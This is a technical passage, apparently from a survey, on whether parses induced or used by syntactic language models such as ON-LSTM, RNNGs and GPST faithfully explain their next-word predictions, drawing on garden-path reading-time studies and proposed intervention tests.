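Some models that seem to learn trees never build one. PRPN (the parsing-reading-predict network) uses learned gates on its attention to imitate a tree. The model in *Ordered Neurons* (2018), known as ON-LSTM, ranks the cells of an LSTM's memory. When it erases a high-ranking cell, it must also erase those below it. The idea is that information about a long phrase should end up in the high-ranking cells because it stays useful for longer, so a large loss of memory should mark the start of a new large phrase. Neither model generates brackets or composes phrases, and researchers obtain the trees afterwards with a separate procedure. For ON-LSTM, this procedure scores each word by how much memory the network erased there, splits the sentence before the word with the highest score, and repeats this within each part.

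In *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) examined how much of the result comes from the procedure, and found that it cannot produce some trees. For example, if the first split in "some trees grow branches leftwards" comes before "grow", that word still has the highest score in the right-hand part, so the next split must separate it from "branches leftwards". The procedure can therefore never group "grow branches" after that first split. It can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees for five words, but only 2,327 of the 4,862 for ten. It also favours right-branching trees, which suits English. When the scores are in random order, it is twice as likely to make a phrase of the last few words as of the first few.

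They then applied the procedure to an ordinary LSTM, adding up the values of its forget gates.

| Source of the scores | F1, standard procedure | F1, mirrored procedure |
|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, best layer | 47.7 | – |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers | 47.0 | 33.8 |
| Random | 19.9 | 16.8 |

An LSTM with no special design for trees did almost as well as ON-LSTM on sentences of all lengths combined, though somewhat worse on short ones. Mirroring the procedure, so that the splitting word goes in the left-hand part instead of the right, lowered the LSTM's F1 by 13 points with no change to the network.

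The trees reflect both the network and the procedure that builds them from its gate values. Random scores gave an F1 of about 20, so the gates must contain information about where phrases begin. But the same gate values produce two quite different trees, and the choice between them doesn't affect the network's predictions. One reason to prefer the standard version is that the network discards stored information when it reaches the first word of a new phrase. Some of the 13 points therefore come from putting boundaries on the wrong side of a word, and the rest come from the bias.

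Researchers also choose which layer of ON-LSTM to take the tree from. Its three layers gave F1 scores of 20.0, 47.7 and 36.6 against linguists' trees, and reporting the second because it scores highest means selecting for plausibility. The gate values are a safer basis than the tree for explaining a prediction, because the model uses them in its computation, while the tree records only the order of some of them.

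An apparent parsing error may describe the network correctly. In *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, Zhang (2020) trained ON-LSTM five times and looked at 30 subordinate clauses such as "before prices stabilize", in which linguists group "prices stabilize" together. In 67 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the run, ON-LSTM instead put the highest split within the clause just before the verb. Zhang suggests that this follows from predicting words from left to right, because "before" can introduce either a clause or a short phrase like "before noon", whereas a verb nearly always starts a large phrase. If that is right, the split marks a point where the network discards much of its memory.

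### Training an RNNG on induced trees

An RNNG can also learn from trees produced by another unsupervised model, which lets researchers compare sources of trees using the same network. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (Kim, Dyer and Rush, 2019) uses trees from PRPN, ON-LSTM and two probabilistic grammars, a neural grammar and a compound grammar. Both grammars have 30 phrase categories and 60 word categories, and they learn from text without punctuation. In the neural grammar, a network computes one set of rule probabilities for the whole language, while the compound grammar adjusts the probabilities for each sentence. The grammar tests again measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair.

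| Source of trees | Perplexity | Grammar tests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 95.3 | 60.1% | 47.8 |
| ON-LSTM | 95.2 | 61.7% | 50.6 |
| Neural grammar | 95.8 | 68.1% | 51.4 |
| Compound grammar | 89.8 | 70.0% | 58.1 |
| Annotated | 80.6 | 70.4% | 71.9 |
| None (plain LSTM) | 86.2 | 60.9% | – |

The RNNGs trained on trees from ON-LSTM and from the neural grammar had almost the same perplexity and F1, but their grammar scores differed by more than 6 points. So the content of the trees affects grammar scores in ways that perplexity and agreement with linguists' trees (F1) don't measure. The compound grammar's trees worked about as well on the grammar tests as annotated trees, even though their F1 was 14 points lower. The compound grammar itself was a very poor language model, with a perplexity of 196.3 and a score of 50.7 per cent on the same tests, where guessing would give 50.

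At first, none of the induced trees improved on the plain LSTM's perplexity. Kim, Dyer and Rush then continued training with the unsupervised method described above, which let the trees change. The RNNG that started from the compound grammar improved to a perplexity of 83.7, 76.1 per cent on the grammar tests and an F1 of 66.9. Those that started from PRPN and ON-LSTM stayed below 62 per cent on the grammar tests. The same method fails to beat right-branching trees on this text when it starts from scratch, so the starting trees seem to matter a great deal. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best run of each source, which the researchers picked by agreement with annotated trees.

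### Unsupervised trees at a larger scale

These models learned from about a million words. *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (Hu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes GPST, an unsupervised syntactic language model trained on 9 billion tokens. Its composition model processes a whole sentence, chooses a binary tree and computes a vector for each phrase. It learns by predicting every word from the context on both sides. GPST's other part, a Transformer, generates the words and the tree from left to right, using the phrase vectors as inputs.

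Hu and colleagues found that the two objectives favour different trees. When the loss from next-word prediction could affect the choice of tree, the trees became more left-branching, perhaps because such trees gather more of the earlier context into each vector. They therefore let only the two-sided objective change the scores that select the tree. Without this restriction, F1 fell from 57.5 to 42.5. GPST's trees are thus more plausible because next-word prediction was kept from shaping them. The trees may still influence the model's predictions, since the Transformer receives the phrase vectors, but they are not the ones that next-word prediction would have favoured.

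GPST's Transformer can also attend to all its earlier states, so information can reach its predictions without passing through the tree. How much the model relies on the tree is uncertain. After training on about 116 million tokens of Wikipedia, the small GPST scored 73.4 on syntactic generalization, compared with 66.6 for a GPT-2 of similar size. After training on the 9-billion-token corpus, the small GPST scored 82.6 and the small GPT-2 83.3, while the medium GPST scored 87.2 and the medium GPT-2 83.0. Hu and colleagues caution that these scores vary a lot, and the medium GPT-2 scored slightly below the small one.

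Another version of GPST replaced every phrase vector with the same placeholder, so the Transformer still had the shape of the tree but no composed content. This version averaged 71.6 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 72.2 for the original GPST and 71.4 for GPT-2. Most of GPST's small advantage over GPT-2 on these tasks therefore depended on the phrase vectors.

Self-taught trees also tend to vary between training runs. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, found this in a model that classified sentences well using trees that resembled no known grammar. Zhang's five runs of ON-LSTM had nearly identical perplexities (standard deviation 0.06), but their trees agreed with one another at an F1 of only 65.7, compared with 24.8 for random trees. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding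 Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, retrained GPST and two other architectures on about 100 million tokens and found that the trees of all three varied significantly.

When trees vary between training runs, a tree from one run cannot explain the predictions of another, even if both runs used the same training text. Each tree can still be faithful to the run that produced it. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) describes a model whose runs ranged in quality from 0.01 to 1.00, and merges their parses into a consensus. The consensus may well be a better parse of the sentence, but it need not match the tree that any single run used.

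## Changing the parse and measuring the next word

A network trained on annotated trees and one trained on trivial trees differ in their weights as well as their trees. A more direct test of the parse's influence substitutes one parse for another in a single trained network. The words and weights stay the same, so only the parse can account for a change in the next word's probability.

### Forcing a parse

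This test is easy to run on a syntactic language model. The training program already makes an RNNG follow the correct actions, even where the network assigns others a higher probability. An experimenter can likewise force any sequence of actions that keeps the brackets well formed, and then read off p(next | w, y).

An ordinary language model has no explicit parse to replace, as an RNNG does. Researchers first have to train a probe, a small network that finds a parse in the model's internal vectors, and then adjust those vectors until the probe finds a different one. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, did this with GPT-2, and at best made the continuation that fitted the new parse about eight times as likely. Only one of their three types of probe steered the model as expected, so when such an intervention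 fails, the probe may be the cause.

A forced parse can still be a poor test if it puts the network in a state it never reached in training, as with the right-branching RNNG. The fairest test uses a sentence whose beginning has two grammatical parses, both of kinds the network could have learned.

### Garden-path sentences

The beginning of "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" has the same two readings as the earlier example that ended in "was upset". Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads readers to a reading that "remained" then rules out. They call the resulting slowdown the garden-path effect, and measure it by comparing the reading time for "remained" with the time for the same word in "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm", which has only one reading.

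Huang et al. (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, collected reading times from 2,000 people. Each person pressed a key to reveal each word of a sentence, and the time between presses counted as the reading time. The study used 24 sets of garden-path sentences, each with three types. The words or comma in brackets remove the ambiguity.

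| Sentence | First reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm | She fed the lamb | Someone fed the lamb to her |
| The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm | She found the lamb | She found out something about it |
| When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm | She attacked the lamb | She attacked, and the lamb remained calm |

Within each set, all three types continue with the same three words, so word choice cannot explain why one type is harder than another. Readers took more than 300 milliseconds longer in total to read those three words when sentences like the one with "fed" lacked "who was".

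Language models predict the direction of the effect but underestimate its size. In Timkey and colleagues' summary of the earlier results, GPT-2's surprisal over the three words was about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. On ordinary sentences, each extra bit went with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time. GPT-2 therefore predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

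### Twenty RNNGs and twelve beam widths

Timkey and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because language models keep more readings at once than people do. Someone who has only the wrong reading in mind should find "remained" very surprising. Researchers can't limit the number of readings in GPT-2, but they can set how many parses an RNNG keeps at each word by changing its beam width.

Timkey and colleagues trained 20 RNNGs, five for each combination of two corpora and two orders of building the tree, top-down and left-corner. One corpus was 42 million words of news. The other was BabyLM, 100 million words of speech to children, subtitles, stories and Wikipedia articles. The researchers then computed surprisal with 12 beam widths, from a single parse to 1,000. They held the width of the search between words constant, so only the number of parses kept at each word varied.

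All 20 models used Noji and Oseki's implementation of the stack-only RNNG, so they have no buffer through which the words could affect predictions without going through the parse.

Timkey and colleagues also created two conditions by changing the set of parses directly. In the forced garden path, they grouped the 1,000 parses in the widest beam by their reading of the sentence and averaged over only those with the wrong reading, which in the example are the parses where "fed" is the main verb. A beam of width 1 would not have had the same effect, because it keeps only one parse and many parses can share a reading.

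The other condition, which Timkey and colleagues call fully parallel, guaranteed that the correct reading was among the parses, which even the widest beam does not. They replaced the ambiguous verb with one that allows only the correct reading, changing "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation" to "The suspect given the file deserved further investigation". They ran the beam search on the new sentence and checked by hand that it had found the correct structure. They then put "sent" back into the resulting trees, had the RNNG recompute the probabilities, and added these parses to the ones from the original search.

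### The same words under different parses

A garden-path effect on its own is not a test of the parse, because the unambiguous version contains extra words or punctuation. Comparing the two special conditions removes this problem. Let S_forced and S_parallel be the surprisals in the ambiguous sentence, and S_clear the surprisal in the unambiguous one. Both conditions use the same value of S_clear, so it cancels:

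(S_forced − S_clear) − (S_parallel − S_clear) = S_forced − S_parallel

The two conditions use identical words and the same network, and differ only in the set of parses. The effect was consistently larger in the forced condition, for models trained on either corpus. If every parse gave the next word the same probability, an average over one set of parses would equal an average over any other. The parse therefore influences the prediction in these RNNGs, in the direction that grammar requires. This is more direct evidence than an ablation can give, because the comparison doesn't involve retraining or removing any part of the network.

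The results with ordinary beams are mostly consistent with this. Effects were largest at widths between 2 and 10 and shrank as the beam grew. Timkey and colleagues also confirmed that narrow beams gave the correct reading less weight before the word that resolves the ambiguity. In the top-down models trained on news, however, the effect for sentences like the one with "fed" was barely larger at width 10 than at the largest widths. Changing the beam width is also less precise than using the two special conditions, because a narrow beam discards parses for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity.

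Timkey and colleagues converted surprisal into reading time using a statistical model fitted to ordinary sentences that the same participants had read. The model accounted for the length, frequency and position of each word, and for the surprisal of the two words before it. The predicted slowdowns for garden-path sentences were orders of magnitude smaller than the human ones at every beam width and in the forced condition. *LM surprisal underpredicts garden path effects even with limited syntactic parallelism* (Timkey and Linzen, 2025) reports an earlier version of the experiment with five left-corner RNNGs. In that version, the human slowdowns were 125 milliseconds for the type with "fed", 45 for the one with "found" and 112 for the one with "attacked". Timkey and Linzen attributed the shortfall to the RNNGs giving ungrammatical continuations too much probability.

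Both studies were testing the theory that surprisal accounts for all the difficulty human readers have with a word. Timkey and colleagues conclude that the theory fails even when the number of parses is limited, and that readers probably also reanalyze sentences in a separate process. They do not ask whether the parse faithfully explains the RNNG's own predictions, so any answer is an inference from their results.

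### Why a single parse produced the smallest effect

A beam with only one parse produced the smallest effect, though it should have produced the largest if fewer parses produce larger effects. Timkey and colleagues inspected the parses from this beam and found that most were very poor in both versions of the sentence. The disambiguating word was therefore a bad continuation in both, with similarly high surprisal. To illustrate with invented figures, surprisals of 14 bits in the ambiguous sentence and 8 in the unambiguous one give an effect of 6 bits. If bad parses raise these to 16 and 15, the effect falls to 1 bit.

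The top-down order probably explains some of the bad parses. Even in the unambiguous version, the correct tree needs two open noun phrases before "The", and a search that keeps a single parse will usually have opened only one, so the relative clause has no proper place in the tree when "who" arrives. A left-corner model can postpone the choice of how many to open, but its effects were also smallest at width 1, so committing too early to one parse must cause other errors.

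A garden-path effect can therefore be small even when the parse matters a great deal. Anyone using these effects to measure the parse's influence should check the surprisal in each version as well as the difference.

### Why the wrong parse did not rule out the word

A reader who sees the forced parse, in which the girl feeds the lamb, can tell from English grammar that "remained" is impossible. The RNNG still gives the word enough probability that its surprisal is far too low to account for human reading times. This may be because the parse doesn't explain the model's prediction, but there are several other possible causes.

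One is that softmax gives every word in the vocabulary some probability. Suppose that under the wrong parse the network gives 1 per cent of its probability to words that do not fit, spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000. "Remained" then has a surprisal of about 22 bits. If its surprisal in the unambiguous sentence is 10 bits, the effect is 12 bits, making the word about 4,000 times less likely. That would be a very strong influence, but at GPT-2's rate of 2 milliseconds per bit, 12 bits predicts a slowdown of only 24 milliseconds.

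At the same rate, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds over three words would require 150 bits, or 50 per word, so the wrong parse would have to make each word about 10^15 times less likely. Training on 100 million words is not enough to justify such extreme probabilities. The conversion rate for an RNNG may differ from GPT-2's, but human reading times are an unsuitable standard for deciding whether a parse influences a prediction.

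Another possible cause is the contents of the stack. Under the wrong parse, the top item just after the noun phrase closes is the vector for "the lamb". Many noun phrases in the training text are subjects with a verb right after them, and the summary of the stack tends to reflect its top items most strongly. The network may therefore raise the probability of "remained" because it goes well with "the lamb", even though the tree makes the lamb an object. Routing would still hold, since the information comes from a phrase vector on the stack, but the brackets and labels would not be enough to derive the prediction. Replacing "the lamb" with "him" would test this explanation. If it is right, the surprisal of "remained" under the wrong parse should rise, because "him" cannot be its subject.

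The way the parses were sorted may also have left some in the forced condition that made "remained" more likely without representing the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb. Such a parse has "fed" as the main verb but treats "the lamb" as the start of a new clause, as in "The girl said the lamb remained calm". English does not allow this with "fed", but an RNNG can give such a parse a little weight, so the beam may have contained some.

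Errors in the training trees are another possible cause. An automatic parser with an F1 of 95 on the Penn Treebank produced the trees, and some of its mistakes are probably on reduced relative clauses like "fed the lamb". If it sometimes labels "fed" as the main verb in sentences where another verb follows, the RNNG learns that this pattern is acceptable. The RNNGs made more parsing errors than this parser, with average F1 scores between 85.0 and 92.3. Results for the two corpora were very similar, so the peculiarities of one kind of text are not the cause, but the same parser annotated both. Even then, a parse could be a faithful explanation. The network would be using it according to a slightly wrong grammar, so a reader who applied the right one would misjudge the prediction.

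Finally, the link between surprisal and reading time may be wrong. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. Surprisal largely explained the slowdown when readers moved on from the difficult word, but not their tendency to go back and reread. A key-press experiment combines both effects in a single reading time. Part of the 300 milliseconds is probably time spent repairing a wrong reading, which the probability of the next word need not reflect.

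However, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, produced garden-path effects nearly as large as those in humans from surprisal alone. They trained GPT-2 further on reading times for garden-path sentences and tested it on sentences with different verbs. At the word after the disambiguating one, the smallest GPT-2 predicted between 7 and 19 per cent of the human slowdown before this training, depending on the type of sentence, and between 73 and 83 per cent after it. Its perplexity on a set of stories rose from 53 to 80, so it became worse at predicting ordinary text.

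The two studies disagree about whether surprisal can explain human reading, but both suggest that how closely a model matches human reading times is not evidence of whether a parse produced its predictions. Yoshida and colleagues' model comes close to those times and displays no parse at all. The RNNGs match them poorly, but their parses may still have produced their predictions. The forced parses show that the parse influences the prediction, but not how much of the prediction it controls.

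### Swapping the trees of two readings

An experimenter could run a stronger test of that question by swapping individual trees, exchanging phrase vectors between sentences, or disabling the buffer in a trained network. Existing models would allow all three tests, but as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one on a syntactic language model.

The forced and fully parallel conditions average over many parses. A tree swap would compare just two, one for each reading, and record the change in the probability of a word:

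effect = log₂ p(next | w, y_right) − log₂ p(next | w, y_wrong)

Both parses should stop right after "lamb", because an open verb phrase in either one would reveal that a verb was coming. A faithful parse should produce a large positive effect for "remained". The effect should be negative for a full stop, which can follow "The girl fed the lamb" only if the girl did the feeding. Swapping two parses that differ in a detail irrelevant to the next word should have little effect. For the LSTM with an independent parser, the effect would always be zero.

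Unambiguous verbs provide a baseline for judging the size of the effect. "The girl gave the lamb" allows only the wrong reading, and "The girl given the lamb" only the right one. The difference in the surprisal of "remained" after these two beginnings measures how much the network's prediction changes between the readings when the words and the parse agree. If that difference is 10 bits and swapping the trees of "The girl fed the lamb" changes the surprisal by 6 bits, the parse accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the contrast, and the form of the verb presumably accounts for the rest. The closer the figure is to 100 per cent, the better the parse explains the choice between readings. Timkey and colleagues have already built suitable trees for the fully parallel condition, so the test would need little new work.

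In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) used a similar scale to test GPT-2, an ordinary Transformer. They took four attention heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject and forced them to attend to another noun. A score of 1 means that the model continues the sentence as if only the real subject were present, and 0 as if only the other noun were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The change may be modest because GPT-2 has the same information elsewhere. A weak response to a tree swap would be harder to explain this way in a stack-only RNNG, because no information about earlier words bypasses the stack.

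### Exchanging phrase vectors

A tree swap tests influence, but an experimenter can test routing by keeping the tree fixed and exchanging the contents of a phrase. Research on causal abstraction, which asks whether a network works the same way as a simpler, readable algorithm, has a standard procedure for this. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls it a source-to-base intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a source sentence and saves one internal value, then runs it on a base sentence, puts the saved value in the same place and lets the computation continue.

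Suppose the source is "The hungry cats", the base is "The hungry cat", and the saved value is the vector for the noun phrase. In a stack-only RNNG with the original composition step, replacing the base's noun phrase vector with the saved one makes its stack identical to the source's, so the network must make the same prediction for both.

The test becomes informative when words can also affect the prediction without going through the phrase vector, as in an RNNG with a buffer. In the test, its stack would hold a plural phrase vector while its buffer held singular words. If routing holds, and the subject affects the prediction only through the phrase vector, the probabilities of "meow" and "meows" should be exactly those that follow the plural subject. If the network relies only on the buffer, the probabilities should not change. A result in between would show how much the phrase vector controls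 the choice of verb.

The same exchange would work in a Transformer that keeps finished phrases visible. The saved values would be the vectors at the closing bracket, and the experimenter would have to replace them in every layer because each layer computes them anew. This would test Wang and colleagues' suggestion that flat-tree models learn to collect information about a phrase at its closing bracket. If they do, replacing the vectors there should change the predicted verb even though the model can still attend to the old words.

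Swapping phrase vectors can also test sufficiency. "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets" have the same brackets and phrase labels, and both need a singular verb. If the tree and the number of the main noun were sufficient to explain the prediction, swapping the two phrases' vectors would not change the choice between "is" and "are". A shift towards "are" with the vector from the "cabinets" phrase would mean that the vector passes on the number of the wrong noun. In a stack-only RNNG, changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" has the same effect as swapping the vectors, so the test needs no access to the network's internals.

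### Setting the stack against the buffer

The third test, which Kuncoro and colleagues did not run, disables the buffer after training by replacing its vector. If routing holds, every next-word probability should stay the same, provided the action history does not encode the words either.

The replacement vector should come from a sentence that differs in only one word, to limit the mismatch that a vector from an unrelated sentence can cause. The experimenter could combine the stack for "The hungry cat" with the buffer and history for "The hungry cats", and the other way round. The network could have computed each part itself, and the parts would conflict only in grammatical number.

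| Stack | Buffer and history | Verb if the stack decides | Verb if the other two decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | meows | meows |
| Singular | Plural | meows | meow |
| Plural | Singular | meow | meows |
| Plural | Plural | meow | meow |

The two middle rows distinguish between the possibilities. Kuncoro and colleagues conjecture that the full RNNG overfits to its buffer and history. If they are right, the verb will at least partly follow the buffer and history in some sentences. The size of the shift would indicate how much of the subject-verb agreement takes place outside the displayed parse.
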